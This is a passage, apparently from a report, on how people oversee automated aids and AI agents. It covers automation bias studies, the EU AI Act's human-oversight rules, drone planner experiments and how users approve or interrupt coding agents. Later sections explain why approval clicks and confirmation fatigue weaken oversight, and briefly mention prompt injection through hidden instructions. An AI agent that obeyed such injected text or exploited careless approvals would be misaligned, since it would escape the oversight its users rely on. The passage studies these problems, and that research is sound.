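This estimate assumes that the model's stated average error of 80 bicycles also held for the 20 hours that participants forecast, and that people who did not use the model had the same average error in both groups. With the fixed model, 51.1% used it, so 128.3 = 0.511 × 80 + 0.489 × N, and the non-users' error N is about 179. With limited adjustment, 73.9% used it, so 109.5 = 0.739 × U + 0.261 × 179, and the users' error U is about 85. On these assumptions, adjusting the predictions made them about 5 bicycles worse. If users had left the predictions unchanged, the group's average error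 would have been about 106. Wider use therefore reduced the error by about 22 bicycles, and the adjustments added back nearly 4.

These figures are illustrative, because Bohlen and colleagues did not publish separate errors for users and non-users. The test hours may have been harder or easier to forecast than usual. If the model missed by 88 bicycles, by the same calculation the adjustments did no harm, and if it missed by 70, they increased the error by about 11. The 23 people who refused even the adjustable model may also have been worse forecasters than the 45 who refused the fixed one. If they missed by about 193, the adjustments again did no harm. Bohlen and colleagues do report that most departures from the model increased the error, which suggests that the adjustments did some harm. The benefit of wider use depends less on the model's error, staying between about 19 and 27 bicycles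 for model errors from 70 to 88.

On the same assumptions, people who could change the predictions freely increased the error by about 20 bicycles. They still did well as a group because none of them had to forecast without the model. Their results varied much less from person to person than in the other groups, probably because seeing the predictions prevented the wildest guesses. An employer who required everyone to use the fixed model would get an error of 80, the best result, but nobody could correct the model on a day when it failed badly.

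### When the aid is worse than the person

Letting people adjust an aid's answers improves accuracy when the gain from wider use exceeds the loss from the adjustments. The gain is the increase in the share of people who use the aid, multiplied by how much more accurate the aid is than the person. The loss is the share of people who use the aid, multiplied by how much their adjustments reduce its accuracy. If the aid is less accurate than the person, wider use makes decisions worse.

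Suppose the bicycle company uses its model in a new city where cycling habits are different. The model's forecasts are now off by 140 bicycles, while those local staff make without it are off by 100. The same shares of people use the model as before, and adjusting its forecasts still adds 5 bicycles to the error.

| Case | Average error with a fixed model | Average error with limited adjustment |
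|---|---|---|
| Model misses by 80, people alone by 179 | 128 | 110 |
| Model misses by 140, people alone by 100 | 120 | 133 |

The adjustable version would do better than the fixed one only if staff corrected the model's predictions by more than 12 bicycles of error each, on average. Local knowledge might allow that, and staff would probably use the model less if they knew how bad it was. But they may not know, because people who use decision aids often do not find out straight away whether a prediction was correct. Sele and Chugunova left out feedback for this reason. Taking part can also give people a false impression of quality, much as the animated search raised trust in a poor solver.

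### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias makes operators less likely to correct an aid's mistakes. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, such as when a drone operator overlooks a target that the planner left out. It can also lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it, such as when an operator approves an attack on a target that the map shows as friendly.

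*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew the aid could be wrong and the instruments were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

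| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to report | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, people made errors they hardly ever made without it, but they performed better overall. They gained about 11 correct responses when it was right and lost about 6 when it was wrong. If they had relied on it just as much however often it failed, the benefit would have disappeared once it failed on about one event in five. This comparison counts every event equally, although in an aircraft a missed engine fire would matter far more than a missed radio call.

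The students underestimated the aid. They thought that it reported about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94% for both. They still followed nearly two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more of these errors of commission (r = 0.66). The students answered the questions afterwards, so some may have been explaining what they had already done.

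In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues looked for the same errors among professional pilots of computerised cockpits. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the engine display falsely reported a fire. The pilots had been reminded during preparation that five other indicators would also show a real fire, but nearly all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

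Skitka also tested remedies with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Having a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, nor did adding "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions or telling students that they must check them. Students who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it made 2.59 errors of commission out of a possible 6, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Their errors of omission did not fall significantly. An operator who knows about the bias can check the aid's instructions, but the aid gives none when it misses something.

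None of these students had helped to produce the aid's instructions. Taking part might reduce errors of omission if it makes operators look at information they would otherwise leave to the machine, as the pilots who sketched their own routes did. It would probably help only with the part of the plan they worked on. A drone operator who has spent two minutes on the eastern half of the map may not know that the plan leaves out a target in the west.

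### Professionals given wrong AI advice

Medical trials show that professionals follow wrong advice too. *Augmentation or erosion* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

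These gaps include both the help from good suggestions and the harm from bad ones, so they overstate how much harm a wrong suggestion does compared with no suggestion. A tool in clinical use would hopefully also be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. Even so, very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Some of this effect may have little to do with automation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the medical advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors significantly less accurate whichever label it had. Explanations are not a reliable remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced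 clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

The people who gain most from an aid may also be the least able to correct its mistakes. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's lists of possible diagnoses significantly improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased lists markedly reduced these gains. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, people who reported more professional experience relied less on the AI. According to the study, they may therefore also make too little use of accurate advice.

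*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians made too little use of good advice. Physicians who could consult a large language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, and the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it. On those cases, greater acceptance would have improved the physicians' decisions a good deal. However, the cases were written summaries that already contained the relevant facts, and with a real patient somebody has to find those out first.

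### What a person adds to an accurate aid

Several trials have compared people using an AI with the AI alone. According to *AI Consilium*, a second randomised trial found that doctors managed patients' care better with the language model GPT-4 than without it, but took longer and did not reliably outperform the model alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with an AI than without it, whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs, but neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone. People who judge first may therefore do better than they would unaided, without adding anything to what the AI could do by itself. Wang and Baiocchi also cite a 2024 paper by Vaccaro and colleagues on how people and algorithms can work badly together.

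The arithmetic makes it hard for a person to improve on an accurate aid. The person must repair more of its wrong answers than they spoil of its right ones. If p is the share of answers that the aid gets right, this means:

(1 − p) × share of wrong answers repaired > p × share of right answers spoiled

Suppose an operator changes 5% of an aid's right answers to wrong ones. If the aid is right 80% of the time, the operator must correct 20% of its wrong answers to break even. If it is right 90% of the time, they must correct 45%, and at 95% they must correct 95%. Once the aid is right more than about 95.2% of the time, they lower accuracy even if they correct every mistake. As aids improve, operators need to change fewer answers and choose them more carefully. An operator who lowers accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent a disaster and the errors they introduce do little harm.

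The balance can also shift as people get used to an aid. If a hospital's doctors become less careful over a year, an aid that helped in the first week might do harm by the end. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, the difference that past use makes once the aid is gone. If the doctors have lost some of their own skill, they will also be worse at correcting the aid's mistakes.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

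The European Union's AI Act relies on people to catch some of the mistakes of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the provision, requires designers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions;
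- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene or bring it to a safe stop.

The requirement does not apply yet. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. Systems already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October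 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The power to override an output is a form of outcome control, and the experiments give little reason to expect that it will prevent serious errors by itself. Participants in the study by Sele and Chugunova could make any change they liked, but they corrected the worst errors least. They were mostly young people with no special knowledge of the task, so a trained overseer with information that the system lacks might do much better. Sele and Chugunova argue that a human in the loop may not be a desirable default for every decision. But the law has purposes besides accuracy. Oversight can also preserve human agency and make someone accountable, and people may reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy in return.

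Skitka's training reduced errors of commission by about a third, which gives some support to the duty to keep people aware of automation bias. But the training did not significantly reduce errors of omission, and reminders to verify had no effect. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that awareness will be hard to enforce and that the law, by focusing on providers, neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital that buys a well-designed system can still give each doctor too many cases to check.

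For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The pairs in Skitka's study did no better than individuals, but they worked together at one simulator, and the co-pilots also had sums to do. Separate checks could work better because neither person can assume that the other has looked.

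*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how authorities could check whether human oversight meets legal requirements. One practical test would be to plant known errors among realistic cases in a simulation, then count how many errors the overseers fix and how many correct outputs they spoil. An overseer who fixes 60% of the errors and spoils 2% of the correct outputs would raise the accuracy of a 95% accurate system to 96.1%, but lower that of a 99% accurate system to 97.6%.

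## Fast decisions, heavy workloads and AI agents

An operator can catch a planner's mistakes only if they have time to look for them. Suppose an automated planner proposes a new schedule every 30 seconds, and comparing it with the current one takes 12 seconds. Checking every proposal then takes 40% of the operator's time, and they also have to identify targets. If each comparison took 40 seconds, the operator would have to skip some proposals or approve them unread. Most experiments on taking part in decisions gave people enough time to think, so they don't show whether taking part has the same effects at this pace.

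### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested three rates at which the planner in the drone simulator asked operators to consider a new schedule. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, explain that the planner could produce schedules within seconds but alerted operators only every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Operators could ignore an alert, and they could open a comparison of the current and new schedules whenever they liked. The researchers call opening this comparison "replanning", whether or not the operator then accepts the new schedule. Until an operator accepted a new schedule, the vehicles kept following the last approved one and could swap tasks among themselves.

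Rapid replanning increased operators' workload and made the whole system perform worse. Operators who replanned when the planner prompted them performed better and had a lower workload than those who ignored the prompts. At least a third ignored them, and some of these operators replanned rapidly on their own, which added to their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Even when prompts came every 120 seconds, operators generally could not wait that long, and Clare and colleagues suggest that they may have been bored.

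A rough calculation suggests that operators who ignore the prompts and replan more often could become too busy to work well. Suppose each comparison takes 12 seconds and other duties fill 35% of the operator's time. The operator is then busy 45% of the time when replanning every 120 seconds, 62% when replanning every 45 seconds, and 75% when replanning every 30 seconds. In Clare's (2013) computer model of operators in this simulator, described in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, operators become less effective when they are busy more than 70% of the time. An operator who is prompted every 120 seconds but replans every 30 seconds would exceed that threshold and lose the benefit of the slower rate.

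The researchers set the rate of the prompts, but operators chose whether to follow them, so the second comparison is weaker evidence. An operator whose mission is going badly may replan repeatedly to rescue it. Cummings and colleagues also found that poor performance was associated with negative attitudes to unmanned aircraft, and that people with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the planner and perform better. Some of the advantage of following the prompts may therefore come from the kind of person who followed them. Following a prompt also only means looking at a schedule, so an operator who follows every prompt may still reject most of the schedules.

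In their follow-up, Clare and colleagues let operators choose how often they were prompted. All 29 participants had used the simulator before, and each flew three 15-minute missions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Operators could change the interval to anything from 1 to 360 seconds with an on-screen dial, and could also turn the prompts off. They used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions.

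Many operators stayed close to the interval they had started with. In missions that began with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, the median interval over the whole mission was the same as the starting one, while in those that began at 120 seconds it fell to 93. But the starting interval made no significant difference to how often operators actually replanned or how busy they were. Being able to choose the pace apparently helped them keep their workload steady.

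It did not improve performance overall. Operators also found the fewest targets, and tracked them for the least time, in missions that started with prompts every 30 seconds. This is puzzling, because they were no busier in those missions and did not replan significantly more often. The alerts themselves may have distracted them, or the missions may have differed in difficulty. Clare and colleagues designed the missions to be similar, but do not say whether each starting interval was always used with the same mission.

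### Priming operators to distrust the planner

Busy operators may accept a proposal because they have no time for anything else. One of Clare's participants wrote, "If there was a lot happening it was easier to just trust" the planner. Clare points out that overloaded operators may rely on the planner more without trusting it more. The air traffic controllers at Shannon likewise accepted more advice when traffic was heavy. High acceptance in a fast task is therefore poor evidence that operators are satisfied with the solutions.

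Changing operators' expectations before a mission can influence them without taking up their time during it. Clare had 48 people fly two 20-minute missions in the simulator. After training, a third of them read six favourable comments from earlier users about the planner, a third read six unfavourable ones, and the rest read none. The planner was good but imperfect, so Clare's model predicted that people who trusted the planner less would intervene more and search more of the map.

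Before the missions, people who had read the favourable comments rated their trust 14% higher than those who had read none. The unfavourable comments did not lower trust significantly. The three groups searched almost exactly the same share of the map, so the prediction failed for the participants as a whole.

The comments had more effect among the 18 people who played video games at least once a week. These gamers started with more trust in the planner than the other participants, but their trust fell to the same level during the missions. Gamers who had read unfavourable comments searched 66.0% of the map on average, compared with 59.6% for those who had read favourable ones. The first group also replanned more often and created more search tasks. Clare describes the difference in area searched as a 10% improvement and suggests that the unfavourable comments kept gamers from over-trusting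 the planner.

The improvement is promising but far from firm. It comes from five people in one group and six in the other, and was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.086), even though the test counted each person's two missions separately. Clare also decided to look closely at gamers only after seeing other results. Because the full groups had nearly identical averages, the non-gamers must have shown the opposite pattern. If both groups searched 63% of the map, the non-gamers who had read unfavourable comments searched about 62% and those who had read favourable ones about 65%, a difference that was also not significant.

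Unfavourable comments may also have led to serious errors. In 14 missions, the operator destroyed a friendly target or attacked when the orders forbade it. People who had read the unfavourable comments flew 11 of these, although they flew only a third of all missions. At two points they were also much slower to answer messages than people who had read favourable comments, which suggests that they had less attention to spare. An operator who distrusts the planner has more to check, and may miss an order while checking.

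The gamers' results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that operators who imposed rapid replans did worse. Gamers were less busy than other participants and compared schedules faster, so they may have been able to replan often without becoming overloaded. Operators also had a good deal to gain from intervening. The vehicles searched 56.2% of the map in Clare's benchmark mission, which had an "obedient" operator, while participants averaged 63.0% and beat the benchmark in 80 of 96 missions. With a better planner, operators would have less to gain, and the same distrust might only slow them down.

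Clare also tried to raise operators' ambitions during the mission. A chart showed their progress next to a line described to them as the average of earlier users. The line came from high performers for half of the participants and from low performers for the other half. People with the higher line searched no more of the map than the others and were 30% less confident about their performance. In their comments, 79% of them mentioned pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of the others. Pushing operators to do more is unlikely to help if they don't know which interventions would improve the result.

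Some parts of a task also don't benefit from more human involvement. Cummings, How and colleagues (2012) found in *The Impact of Human-Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that human help did not significantly improve tasks that needed precise and rapid calculations. An operator with ten seconds to spare would probably help more by telling the automated planner about a new area to search than by rearranging its routes.

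### Editing an agent's plan and approving its steps

AI agents raise the same problem in everyday work. An agent is an AI system that can act through tools, for example by running code or booking a flight. The agent may need dozens of steps to finish one task. A person can edit the plan before the agent starts, or approve, correct or refuse each step as the agent carries it out.

Editing an AI agent's plan gives the user process control, and approving its steps gives them a veto over each action. Each stage lets users catch errors that they might miss at the other. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a morning flight to Amsterdam and an evening flight back. If the plan leaves out the return flight, the user can add it before the agent acts. If the plan is complete but the agent then picks an outward flight at 14:00, the error appears only when the agent is about to book.

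*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of involvement with 248 people recruited online. An agent built on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo helped them with six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. It first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could intervene in the steps, some could do both and some could do neither. At each step, those who could intervene could let the action go ahead, give the agent feedback or specify a different action. Everyone earned a bonus of 5 pence for each good plan and each correct result.

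The table shows how often the agent's actions produced the correct result in three of the tasks and on average.

| Task | Could do neither | Could intervene in steps | Could edit the plan | Could do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges, which the plan wrongly put into one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting and changing alarms, with a correct plan | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| A trip to Japan, with a correct plan but often a wrong choice of itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
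| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The agent carried out one action per step, so the currency task could succeed only if someone split a step of the plan in two. People who noticed the mistake while approving steps could no longer change the plan. In the trip task, the plan was fine, so editing it did not help, but people who could intervene in the steps were able to reject an unsuitable itinerary. These benefits were significant, but most people who could have fixed the errors did not. Even when participants could both edit the plan and intervene in the steps, 87% failed the currency task and 78% failed the trip task.

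Editing also made good plans worse. He et al. rated each plan from 1 to 5, and the three plans that started with a 5 fell to averages between 4.3 and 4.8 when people could edit them. This comparison is a little unfair to the participants, since nobody can improve a plan that already has the top score. But in the alarm task, people who could edit the plan also got the correct result significantly less often. An operator who feels obliged to contribute may do harm when the plan is already good.

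Averaged over the six tasks, being involved in both ways made no reliable difference to success. With about 60 people in each group, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 8. Editing would probably have helped more if more of the plans had been flawed, and approvals would probably have helped more if there had been more errors in the steps.

### Trust in plans that look right

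Involvement did not significantly change how much people trusted the agent. In the study by He and colleagues, participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan with the top score or distrusted a plan with a lower one. Editing did not improve calibration in any task and worsened it in the alarm task. Involvement in the steps also did not significantly improve how well calibrated people's trust in the results was.

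Participants who could not edit the flawed plans trusted them between 79% and 97% of the time, depending on the task and group. He and colleagues think this is because the plans were clearly organised and covered most of what the task required, so they looked right at first glance. One participant wrote, "The planning was really challenging, and I mostly left the default plans".

He and colleagues found no increase in trust in the agent among participants who edited its plans, which suggests that having a say is not enough to make people trust a solution. However, they chose their sample to detect effects of moderate size, so they could have missed a small increase. Editing the plans did not make participants' trust more accurate either, as it should have if taking part teaches people to judge solutions. But unlike the people who changed the electricians' schedules, these participants could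 not see whether an edit had improved the plan. The study also provides little evidence on whether people accept plans that fit their own aims, because everyone worked from the same instructions.

People who could edit plans also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration. They were less confident about the planning than people who did nothing, and those who intervened in the steps were less confident about the execution. Lower confidence may have been justified, since nearly half of the tasks failed, but it did not help people tell failures from successes.

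GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than the models behind current agents, so the study's success rates are out of date. Even in the tasks with top-rated plans, it produced a wrong result 235 times out of 717, often because it could not turn a clear step into a valid action. Better agents make fewer such mistakes, but people may find those mistakes even harder to notice. If only one plan in 50 has a serious flaw and all 50 look equally tidy, a user has little reason to read the next one carefully.

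### How people supervise coding agents

Many programmers already supervise AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions, and they can interrupt the agent at any time.

Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

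This is plausible, but the figures also fit less flattering explanations. An agent that does not stop for approval works for longer in each turn, which leaves more time to interrupt it. A user who interrupted once in every 20 minutes of work would interrupt 5% of one-minute turns and about 10% of two-minute turns, without watching any more closely. The experienced users are also unusual. The study was published in February 2026 and covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before they reached 750 sessions.

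Why users interrupt an agent is more informative than how often they do. Claude classified the interruptions for the study and attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 5% to users changing what they wanted. In both cases the user contributes to the solution. Claude attributed another 17% to the agent being slow, not responding or doing too much, which may show only impatience. In 7% of cases, the user had received enough help to continue alone.

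Agents also stop on their own to ask questions, and on complex tasks Claude Code did so more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. The user can then set the direction of the work by answering one short question. Users contribute less when they are asked to approve an action, which accounted for 11% of stops. Answering an agent's questions may be a good way for people to take part in fast work, if the agent asks at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask necessary ones.

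People seem to supervise AI agents less as the work gets harder. In a sample of actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may also attract experienced users. Some companies may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

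Less intervention can also coincide with better results. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But the models and software were improving at the same time, so this does not show that staff were right to intervene less. The usage data as a whole records how often people approved or interrupted, but not whether they approved mistakes or interrupted good work.

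### When an approval is only a click

An approval counts as taking part if it depends on what the operator is approving. Someone who reads a command, sees that it deletes only temporary files and lets it run has taken part, even though they changed nothing, because they would have stopped a command that deleted the customer database. Someone who would have approved either command has no influence on the result, though their approval may still make them answerable for it.

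Approval rates alone can't distinguish careful users from careless ones. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* puts the approval rate for agents' permission requests at 93%. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user might approve 925 harmless requests and 5 harmful ones. A careless user who refuses 7% of requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as disliking a file name, might approve 884 harmless requests and 46 harmful ones. Both users approve 93% of requests, but the careless user approves about nine times as many harmful ones.

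Researchers therefore need to look at what people do around the approval. Each of the following signs is useful, though most can mislead.

| Behaviour | What it suggests | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the schedule or the changed files before approving | The operator has at least seen the proposal | Looking is not the same as checking |
| Taking longer over long or risky proposals | Attention depends on the content | A skilled operator may need little time |
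| Editing the plan or specifying another action | The operator is changing the solution | The change may make it worse |
| Interrupting with a correction | The operator is following the work | An interruption without a correction may be impatience |
| Refusing harmful proposals much more often than harmless ones | The decision depends on quality | People may be more careful if they suspect a test |

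The last sign is the strongest because it directly measures whether approval depends on the proposal. The others describe effort, which need not lead to better decisions. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, 104 of the 121 participants who could edit plans did so at least once, and 114 of the 124 who could intervene in the steps changed at least one, yet many of them left serious errors in place. Time spent is equally unreliable. Gamers in Clare's experiment who had read unfavourable comments spent, if anything, less time on each schedule than those who had read favourable ones, but they searched more of the map.

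Asking for approval more often may make careful users careless. In August 2026 the software developer Simon Willison argued that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. He preferred Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces these approvals with automated checks, but noted that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. He worried less about accidents such as deleting the wrong files than about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. A user who sees only the agent's next action may be unable to tell that it came from such an instruction.

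People can also take part without approving each step. A programmer might write detailed instructions, limit which files the agent can change, and then turn on automatic approval. The programmer could still answer questions while it runs and test the finished program. This programmer has more influence on the result than someone who approves 200 actions unread. Checking 200 actions at 30 seconds each would take an hour and 40 minutes, so a user with 20 minutes could check only 40.

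It would make sense to spend that time on the actions that matter most. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions in a day would need about eight careful approvals. Users would still need tests or automated checks for the other 992, because a reversible action can also do lasting harm if nobody notices it. For example, a small error in a program can corrupt a company's records for months.
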